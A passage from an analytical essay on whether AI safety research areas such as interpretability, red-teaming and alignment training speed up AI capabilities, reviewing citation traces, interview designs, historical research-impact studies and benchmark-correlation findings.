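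The same choice arises in AI. Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 would reveal mostly recent engineering, but the history of the recurrent layers in both goes back to the delta rule of 1960.

Definitions account for another part of the gap. Comroe and Dripps counted an article as basic research if its authors tried to explain the mechanism behind an effect, even when they had a disease in mind. Of their 567 classifications (some articles fell into more than one class), 350 were basic research, 209 without a clinical aim and 141 with one. Hindsight's teams would probably have called most of the 141 directed research. Reclassifying all of them would cut basic research's share from 62 to 37 percent. TRACES may also have overcounted basic research, because a strict reader could class almost any early study as non-mission if its authors named no specific application. Hindsight's definition of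 an event leaned the other way, toward ideas that someone had tried in a device.

All three studies also gave each item equal weight, so a general theory counted for no more than a better component for a torpedo.

Each study produced the answer that suited the people behind it. The Defense Department wanted efficient weapons research, the National Science Foundation needed reasons to fund research without a mission, and Comroe and Dripps were defending their own field. The choice of time window and definitions can produce such results even if nobody falsifies an interview.

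### An attempt to repeat the medical study

Funders often cited the 62 percent figure in support of basic research, so Grant and colleagues tried to reproduce it for newborn intensive care. Nearly 800 health workers voted in the last round of a survey to choose the most important advances. The researchers then tried to list the knowledge each advance had required, but could not complete this step.

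One problem was how strictly to read the word "essential". Doctors give steroids to women at risk of an early birth because the drugs help the baby's lungs mature. The evidence had existed for years, but hospitals adopted the treatment widely only after a statistical analysis combined the earlier trials. The statistical method was therefore essential, and by the same reasoning so was much of engineering and mathematics. On a stricter reading, every advance had the same uninformative history, from a laboratory discovery through animal tests and human trials to the clinic.

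Grant and colleagues also found no rule that would lead two investigators to the same articles. Comroe and Dripps had asked outside reviewers to repeat part of their selection. The reviewers chose an average of 8.4 articles from each list, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps, who did not report how many articles both groups chose.

Grant and colleagues used citations instead. For each of five advances, they started with recent papers, kept the most cited 5 percent of the references, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. They judged whether each paper was basic research by the journal it appeared in. In their summary, they report that between 2 and 21 percent of the papers were basic research, far below the original study's 62 percent. They concluded that the original study was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

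The first of those criticisms is well supported, but the new figures don't show that 62 percent was wrong. The table behind them gives 23 percent, not 21, as the highest share in the oldest generation. More than a third of the papers in that generation appeared in journals with no classification, and all of them were counted as not basic. Leaving them out changes the range to roughly 3 to 39 percent. The top of that range is close to the 37 percent that Comroe and Dripps found for basic research without a clinical aim. The fields and methods differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that definitions explain a good part of the dispute.

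The steroid treatment began with a sheep experiment that Liggins published in 1969. Lambs born early after a dose of steroids had unexpectedly well-aerated lungs. The treatment took about 30 years to come into widespread use, so a study with a 20-year window would have missed the experiment. If safety research takes even five years to reach products, a trace done today of work from 2024 would also cover too short a period.

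### How people rate their own work

Respondents also have biases that a good choice of window can't remove. For *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016) invited 19,546 researchers at three American universities to compare papers, and 1,819 took part. Each saw up to ten pairs, without citation counts, and chose the paper in each pair that had influenced their own research more. Some pairs included one of the respondent's own papers and one of the ten most cited papers in that respondent's reference lists.

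| Pair | Choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own paper and a top-cited paper by others | Own paper | 61% |
| Two top-cited papers by others | The more cited one | 51% |
| Two of the respondent's own papers | The more cited one | 61% |

In the first kind of pair, respondents preferred their own paper even though it had more citations only 0.5 percent of the time. When both papers were their own and differed by at least 50 citations, they chose the more cited one almost three-quarters of the time, so they didn't simply ignore what other researchers thought of a paper.

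Radicchi and colleagues attribute the preference to self-centredness or familiarity, but they also note that it could arise because most researchers build on their own earlier results. Either way, AI developers would probably give too little credit to outside papers, and safety researchers too much to their own, as the patent researchers had expected of inventors.

Knowing the outcome can also bias answers to questions about what would have happened otherwise. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along (Fischhoff, 1974, *Hindsight*). An engineer who has seen a technique succeed may therefore find it obvious and say the team would soon have thought of it, which makes d too low. The same engineer may dismiss an alternative that failed elsewhere, though it looked promising at the time, which makes d too high.

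### A design for interviewing AI developers

An interview study of AI developers could guard against most of these faults:

1. Before the first interview, fix the time window and the definitions of a safety paper and of an influence. Plan to report the results for several windows.
2. Draw a random sample of capability projects from a list of released models and capability papers. Add abandoned projects wherever companies are willing to name them.
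3. Interview several people from each project separately. Ask what made the system better than the previous one, where each idea came from, and what the team would have done without it. Do not mention safety research yet.
4. Show each person a mixed list of safety papers and ordinary papers, some cited and some not, as in the placebo test. Ask what the team took from each.
5. Interview the people named as sources. Separately, ask the authors of the listed safety papers which systems they believe used their work.
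6. Have two people code every transcript independently, with the titles and authors of the papers hidden.

Because the sample starts from capability projects, the study can estimate how common influence is. If 12 of 60 randomly chosen projects had used a safety paper in a way that mattered, the estimate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 32 percent.

The question about alternatives comes before the list because a paper's title may prompt people to build a story around it. It should ask for a plan, not a rating of importance. Suppose that an engineer says the team got a method working at once with a paper's published code. Without the code, the team would have spent a month on a second method, with an even chance of success, and then a month on a third, again with an even chance. If both had failed, it would have waited about six months for someone else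 to solve the problem. The expected delay is

1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 months

Averaged over two years, that gives a d of 0.125. The engineer's guesses may be poor, but a colleague or anyone with access to the team's old planning documents can check each of them. Notes written before the team knew the result are especially useful, because hindsight can't have changed them.

To tell an uncredited influence from a false report, an interviewer can ask who read the uncited paper, when, and what the team changed afterwards. An influence reported only by the safety paper's author may be wishful thinking. It is more believable when only the developer reports it, because the author may never have heard that the paper was used.

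Two coders are necessary because the same answer can sound like a use to one reader and a courtesy to another. Suppose that they code 100 accounts. Both find an influence in 20 and none in 60, and each finds one in 10 where the other does not. They agree on 80 percent of the accounts, which sounds good, but each reported an influence 30 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce 58 percent agreement. Kappa is then

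(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Publishing the coders' disagreements would show readers that the share of accounts with an influence ranges from 20 percent, if both coders must find one, to 40 percent, if one coder is enough. Comroe and Dripps left out this information.

Getting companies to grant interviews would probably be the hardest part. Project Hindsight used government staff for most of its interviews, partly because its planners expected laboratories to withhold proprietary information from outside contractors. AI companies guard their training methods at least as closely. A study could promise to publish only totals, or it could interview former employees, though many of them have signed confidentiality agreements and some left on bad terms. Refusals would also matter more than sampling error. If the researchers had to approach 80 projects to get their 60 interviews, and 12 of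 those 60 had used a safety paper, the share of all 80 that used one could be anywhere from 15 to 40 percent, depending on how many of the 20 that refused had used one.

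## Can this evidence rank safety research areas by their effect on capabilities?

Citations, adoption records and interviews can each help trace one paper's influence, such as the path from induction heads to H3. A funder choosing between interpretability and red-teaming needs to compare hundreds of papers, most of which nobody will investigate in that much detail. The comparison is fair only if the areas have fixed boundaries, capability gains are measured in the same unit, and every paper has had the same time to be adopted and the same chance of having its adoption traced. Even with perfect data, the ranking can reverse depending on whether the funder compares each area's total effect, the average effect of its papers, or the effect of one more project.

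### An example with real area sizes

In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, the three largest areas are interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398). As a made-up example, suppose we could trace every effect perfectly and found that these areas had sped up AI progress by 4, 3 and 10 weeks respectively. Suppose also that one alignment training paper accounted for 9 of that area's 10 weeks. The rest of the gains came from eight interpretability papers, six red-teaming papers and two other alignment training papers, each of which contributed half a week.

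| | Interpretability | Red-teaming | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 761 | 422 | 398 |
| Total gain (weeks) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Gain per 100 papers | 0.53 | 0.71 | 2.51 |
| Total without the largest paper | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gain per 100 papers without the largest | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

Alignment training has the largest total gain, followed by interpretability and then red-teaming. Red-teaming ranks above interpretability in gain per paper, because it has three quarters of interpretability's total gain but little more than half as many papers. If the paper with the largest gain is removed from each area, alignment training falls from first to last in both total gain and gain per paper. The median paper in each area had no effect.

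Each of these rankings is correct, but for a different question. The total shows how much each area has contributed so far. The average is what a funder should expect from a hundred projects picked at random from the area's past. A researcher choosing a single new project needs the marginal effect, which the table doesn't contain. If the 9-week paper was among the first 50 in alignment training, and the 348 papers after those 50 saved only half a week together, the recent rate would be 0.14 weeks per 100 papers, lower than any figure in the table.

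Dividing by the number of papers is also awkward, because one paper may take a student a month and another may take a large team a year. Dividing by money or working time instead could produce yet another ranking.

### What has to be equal

Moving one paper from one research area to another can change the ranking as much as removing it. Silva and Oduro treat scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, as a separate area with 113 papers. A paper on training with AI feedback could belong there or in alignment training. If the 9-week paper moved to scalable oversight, that area would have at least 7.9 weeks per 100 papers, and alignment training would drop to the bottom. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) avoids this problem by putting RLHF, AI feedback and the more speculative oversight methods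 into one category, "enhancing human feedback". But that category combines techniques that companies already use with others that may never work.

A ranking of research areas could change considerably with the definitions used to sort the papers, even if the sorting is consistent. When Silva and Oduro had a second language model sort a sample, it put 85 percent of the papers in the same group of areas as their own model had (a kappa of 0.83). They also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same conference papers under a broader definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27 percent in its safety class and nearly all the rest in reliability or general machine learning.

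The unit matters just as much, because "weeks of progress" doesn't specify what is progressing. One commenter in *Alignment and capabilities*, an online forum discussion, points out that if capabilities include anything that makes AI more useful to a person or company, then alignment research is by definition part of capability research, though a very small part compared with better chips and software. On that definition, every alignment technique that works has a capability externality. If capability means exam performance instead, RLHF had almost no capability externality. If the 9-week paper in the example resembles RLHF, alignment training would rank first or last depending on the unit.

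Papers in some areas are also newer on average, so they have had less time to influence anyone. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that AI papers most often cite work from two years earlier, so citations to a 2025 paper will probably not peak before 2027. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, and over that period the field shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them. By their figures, about 64 percent of the papers in the groups that include red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards date from 2025, compared with about 53 percent in the group that includes interpretability.

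Counting only the first three years after each paper's publication would correct for this, but at the end of 2026 that leaves only the 320 safety papers from 2020 to 2023, or about 17 for each of the 19 areas. Three years may also be too short. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention took up DeltaNet's delta rule only after a fast training method for it appeared, three years after DeltaNet. Any fixed window, like the one in Project Hindsight, favours areas whose results engineers can use at once over those whose results people must absorb before they can use them.

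Unequal visibility is harder to correct, because the missing cases leave no public record. Delaney and colleagues explain that companies can publish most interpretability research without much risk, whereas publishing robustness research may help attackers. They also expect companies to hold back some work on making models honest, because it would make products more useful and rivals could copy it. If so, some of the safety research with the greatest effect on capabilities is the least likely to be published. Suppose a trace finds 4 weeks of gains in each of two areas, but this is 80 percent of the actual gains in one and 20 percent in the other. The true totals are then 5 and 20 weeks, and the difference can't be detected from the trace.

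Even a careful search can miss published work. One reader of the company review, who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research well, found that it had missed about half of that research from the period it covered. A member of the review team replied that the search had included only papers linked from company websites or with certain keywords in their titles. Keywords work better for some topics than others, so these omissions can distort the relative sizes of research areas as measured by the review.

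### Why the next project may differ from the past

Large effects on capabilities may come from inventions that can be made only once. After developers learn how to train a model on human preferences, later papers on the subject can only improve the method. In the example, 1 of 398 alignment training papers had a large effect. At that rate, the next 100 papers would have a 22 percent chance of including another. But the rates are very uncertain. Interpretability had no such paper among 761, yet its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 250. The example therefore doesn't show that alignment training is more likely than interpretability to produce the next large effect.

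An area at the top of a ranking has probably also been lucky. Any real trace contains errors, and the area with the highest measured effect is more likely than the others to have errors in its favour. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best estimate of an area's true effect is

average + (measured effect − average) × V / (V + W)

where the average is taken over all areas, V is the variance of the true effects and W is the variance of the errors. In the example, the three areas average 5.7 weeks. If errors are typically twice as large as the real differences between areas, W is four times V, and the correction factor is 1/5. A measured effect of 10 weeks for alignment training then becomes an estimate of about 6.5. The area is still first, but most of its lead has gone.

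There is some evidence that influential safety papers differ systematically from the rest. In the analysis that scored 477 safety works for their dependence on capable models, 64 percent of the works needed no frontier model, 33 percent were improved by stronger models but did not require them, and 2.7 percent could not have been done without a frontier model. Among the 96 works with the most citations per year, those shares were 45, 48 and 7.3 percent. These figures measure how much safety research depends on capabilities, not how much it contributes to them. But they suggest that an average over all papers in an area describes the typical paper and is weak evidence about the few that other researchers take up.

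The counterfactual can also change as an area grows. An idea that one researcher misses may go undiscovered for years when the area has only a handful of people, but when it has hundreds, someone else will probably find it soon, so d is lower. The average paper from 2020 could therefore have had a larger effect than one from 2025, even if their ideas were equally useful. But capability research now moves faster and has more money, so a useful idea may reach products sooner. We can't tell from past averages which change matters more.

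### Company papers and the areas they favour

Safety papers from AI companies may influence capabilities more than others for reasons unrelated to their research area. Their authors work near the people who build large models, have more computing power, and attract more readers. In the analysis of safety works, authors from leading AI companies contributed to 36 percent of works with a known affiliation, but 52 percent of the highly cited ones. A ranking that isn't adjusted for this may partly reflect how many company researchers work in each area.

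Gnewuch and Ruas give figures for AI research in general. They compared papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funding source stated in their acknowledgements.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

They also report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding. This comparison exaggerates the difference because each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with public or non-profit funding needed 893. The medians don't have this problem and still show a gap of nearly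 two to one.

Funding type is only weakly correlated with how often an individual paper is cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, about 2 percent. Funding can still distort a comparison of research areas if companies favour some areas much more than others. Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic had produced about two-thirds of the interpretability papers from the three companies they studied.

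Suppose that capability researchers use 6 percent of company papers and 2 percent of all others, whatever the area. If companies write 60 percent of the papers in one area and 20 percent in another, the overall rates are

0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 2% = 4.4%

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%

One area looks over 50% more influential than the other, although its subject made no difference. Comparing company papers only with each other, and non-company papers only with each other, would show that the subject had no effect.

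The correction can also remove too much. A company may choose an area because it expects the results to improve its products. In that case, the area has a high share of company papers because it is useful, and adjusting for that share hides part of what the ranking was meant to measure. It is therefore best to report the ranking with and without the correction. For a university researcher, the rate among papers written outside companies is more relevant, because those papers are most like the one they would write.

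### Benchmark correlations

An alternative to tracing papers is to measure which kinds of safety improve as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled them so that every test counted equally. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that best separated the models. This sum, which captured about 71 percent of the variation, was each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by safety, with higher scores meaning safer, and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

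| Area | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | GPQA, QuALITY | 78, 89 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81 |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79, 62 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 82 |
| Machine ethics | MACHIAVELLI, sycophancy (behaviour) | −50, −67 |
| Robustness to altered or tricky text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 82, 66, 46 |
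| Robustness to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28 to −43 |
| Bias | Three benchmarks | −37 to 33 |
| Lack of weapons-related knowledge | Three subjects | −81 to −88 |

For comparison, the twelve capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. This allows what they call safetywashing, in which developers present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

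Scalable oversight and preference training are near the top of the table and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) is near the bottom, but this order isn't evidence of how much research in each area sped up AI development. The correlations across models show how safety scores change as models become more capable, and would be the same if no capability researcher had ever read a safety paper. GPQA, for instance, is a set of graduate-level science questions, so strong models do well on it whatever safety researchers do. A high correlation is a reason to check whether a new method raised the safety score by making the model more capable.

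The results also don't give each area a single position. Machine ethics appears near both ends of the table, and so does robustness, depending on the benchmark. Calibration depends even on how one scores the same answers. Suppose that a weak model is right 60 percent of the time and always claims to be 60 percent sure, while a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and claims to be 80 percent sure. The weak model is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, combines calibration with accuracy, and in this simple case it equals

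(accuracy − stated confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The weak model scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the strong model scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The strong model's score is lower, and therefore better, despite its poorer calibration. Among real chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, but a measure of the calibration gap alone had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

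Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about a research area were a poor guide to its correlations with capabilities, and they recommend measuring those correlations instead. However, they left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency research. Interpretability, the largest area in Silva and Oduro's count, therefore has no score.

More recent tests of AI agents show that a small set of models can produce a false pattern. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe, and AgentHarm measures how far an agent goes in carrying out harmful tasks. In the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records were worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models,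 the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random samples of seven from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5 in a quarter of the samples.

The link between R-Judge and capability was just as unstable. The correlation between how well models recognised harmless records and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. With the same 20 models, the correlation was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records. The choice of measure could therefore put the same benchmark near the top or the bottom of a list like the one in *Safetywashing*.

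A comparison of research areas has even fewer data points. Silva and Oduro sort safety research into seven groups. Two rankings of seven groups need a correlation of about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Two random rankings of three areas agree completely one time in six, so if a citation trace and a benchmark study ranked three areas in the same order, the agreement would only weakly support either one.

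*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that capability and safety have improved only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. This offers some hope of improving one without the other, but it doesn't show which research areas have done so.

### What companies find useful

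Delaney and colleagues came closer to measuring capability effects by asking how much each kind of safety research helps a company's products. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them by research approach. For each approach, they considered three incentives for companies to work on it: reputation, regulation and usefulness.

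They did not rank the approaches, but their judgements of usefulness suggest a rough order. Training from human feedback has a large, immediate benefit because it makes models much more helpful. More honest models would be more reliable and could open new markets. Interpretability could bring significant benefits indirectly, by helping researchers understand and design models. For this they cite work by Poli and colleagues, the team behind Hyena, a model that drew on interpretability most clearly through H3. Robustness lets companies use AI where mistakes have serious consequences, but sometimes lowers peak performance. Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, has little benefit beyond the chance to release the model more widely. Research that limits power-seeking could make systems less capable and less valuable.

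Like the ranking by total gain in the invented example, this order puts training from feedback ahead of interpretability. But it is a forecast based on incentives, not a measurement of what happened. Delaney and colleagues wrote the review to help funders find neglected topics, and did not set out to assess the possible harm from each approach.

In the sum for E, a more useful approach also has a larger g, because it improves products more, but a smaller d, because companies have more reason to pursue it without an outside paper. Suppose a useful technique brings a gain of 10 weeks, but companies would have developed it almost as soon anyway, so d is 0.05. The paper's effect is half a week. An obscure finding with a gain of 2 weeks and a d of 0.5 has an effect of one week. The area that companies value most may therefore not be the one where another safety paper adds most to capabilities.

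The analysis of 477 safety works gives another ranking, based on how much each area depends on capable models. Research on evaluations and benchmarks depends on them most, and theory least. Of the 104 interpretability works, 86.5 percent needed no frontier model. The author checked ten of the language model's scores by hand and agreed with five. The other five differed by one step, usually because the model had rated stronger AI systems as more important to the work than the author did. The boundary between "helpful" and "unnecessary" is therefore uncertain, but changes to the scoring instructions never put more than 5 percent of works in the top category.

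An area's need for capable models is not a reliable measure of its effect on capabilities. Interpretability has little need for capable models, yet it gave H3's designers the idea for a test that any team could run on two-layer models. An evaluation of the latest system may require that system and still give its developers nothing they can use to build the next one. Research that needs frontier models may add to the demand for them, but that effect comes from the research budget and would not appear in a trace of the findings.

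### When researchers know about the ranking

A ranking that affects grants or reputations would change the behaviour it measures, sometimes for the better. Researchers might check whether new methods improve capabilities, avoid releasing a fast training library with a safety paper, or choose the less risky of two designs. Ren and colleagues want new safety benchmarks to report their correlation with capabilities for much the same reason.

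But researchers could also improve an area's ranking without changing its effect on capabilities. In the example, splitting every alignment training paper into two would cut the area's gain from 2.51 to 1.26 weeks per 100 papers. Reclassifying the 9-week paper as scalable oversight would improve alignment training's ranking even more. A company could stop naming the safety papers behind its training methods, and a sympathetic capability researcher could leave out a citation. The ranking would therefore favor areas whose members were willing to do these things.

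Similar incentives already affect what people call safety research. According to Ren and colleagues, work by well-known safety teams counts as safety almost by default, companies want to appear responsible, and researchers present capability projects as safety projects when they apply for grants. Clear instructions don't prevent misuse of a benchmark either. In BBQ, a test of social bias, questions whose answers are stated in the text are meant to serve as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on these comparison questions have a 77 percent correlation with capability, yet Ren and colleagues note that developers such as Google DeepMind report them as a measure of safety.

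A single headline number can produce a misleading ranking. On the main measure of R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records safe or unsafe, Wang and colleagues found that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models that produced valid answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Ranking research areas by their average effect per paper has a similar problem, since many unused papers would lower an area's average.

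The ranking could be self-fulfilling. If researchers who worry about speeding up AI leave an area ranked near the top, those who stay will worry less on average. They may publish more freely and work more closely with product teams, which would raise the area's effect per paper. Alternatively, those who stay might keep their most useful results private, which would lower the area's measured effect while companies continue to use its ideas.

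Evaluators can limit some of the distortion a ranking causes by scoring only papers that appeared before the ranking was announced, with labels fixed in advance. This protects the evidence about past work but makes the results less useful as a guide to later work, because the researchers who wrote those papers were not responding to a ranking, as later researchers may be.

### Coarse groups or no ranking

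Funders have to choose between areas even without a ranking, and many already have opinions about which ones speed up AI. Ren and colleagues found that intuition predicts benchmark correlations badly, which is a reason to distrust those opinions, although a benchmark correlation is not the same as an area's effect on capabilities. Sorting areas into three broad groups might improve on guesswork without claiming too much: those with a large documented effect, those with a small one, and those whose effect nobody can yet determine.

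Such groups are useful only if areas stay in them when reasonable assumptions change, such as whether to use totals or averages, whether to include an area's largest paper, and how narrowly to define the area. Alignment training fails this test in the example, and the real areas could fail it too. The evidence for a large effect is strongest for training from feedback, but much of it rests on RLHF, which may have saved a few weeks. Interpretability's best-documented effect came through H3 and is probably smaller. There seems to be no case study of red-teaming in similar depth, so it belongs in the unknown group, which doesn't mean it has no effect.

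The argument against ranking areas at all is that people would then avoid safety work that improves capabilities. A contributor to an online debate about capability externalities, who named robustness and RLHF as the obvious examples, argued that avoiding such work means giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays that are worth far less. The contributor added that more capable systems make fewer dangerous mistakes, so some of the gains people want to avoid would also reduce risk.

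One can work out how reliable a ranking must be before it is worth following. Suppose that two areas differ in harm by h per project, and that the ranking identifies the worse one with probability p. Moving a project to the supposedly better area saves h if the ranking is right and costs h if it is wrong, so the expected saving is

p × h − (1 − p) × h = (2p − 1) × h

In the example, the average alignment training paper sped up AI by about three hours more than the average red-teaming paper. If the ranking has a 60 percent chance of being right, moving one project from alignment training to red-teaming avoids an expected 36 minutes of speedup. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the move harms safety research. For a researcher with years of experience in alignment training, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit. A student with no preference loses little by switching, and a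 funder moving a hundred projects would avoid an expected 60 hours of speedup.

Both proposals are for choosing between areas, which is a weakness because projects within an area can differ more than areas do. An interpretability researcher might study a finished model, build a monitor for cyberattacks, or try to train models on fewer examples, and only the last aims at something a capability team would also want. Anyone planning a project can ask whether it will change how developers build models or only how they test them, and whether a company would soon do the same work anyway. The answers are also guesses, but they concern the project's own u, g and d, and they don't depend on how its area is defined.
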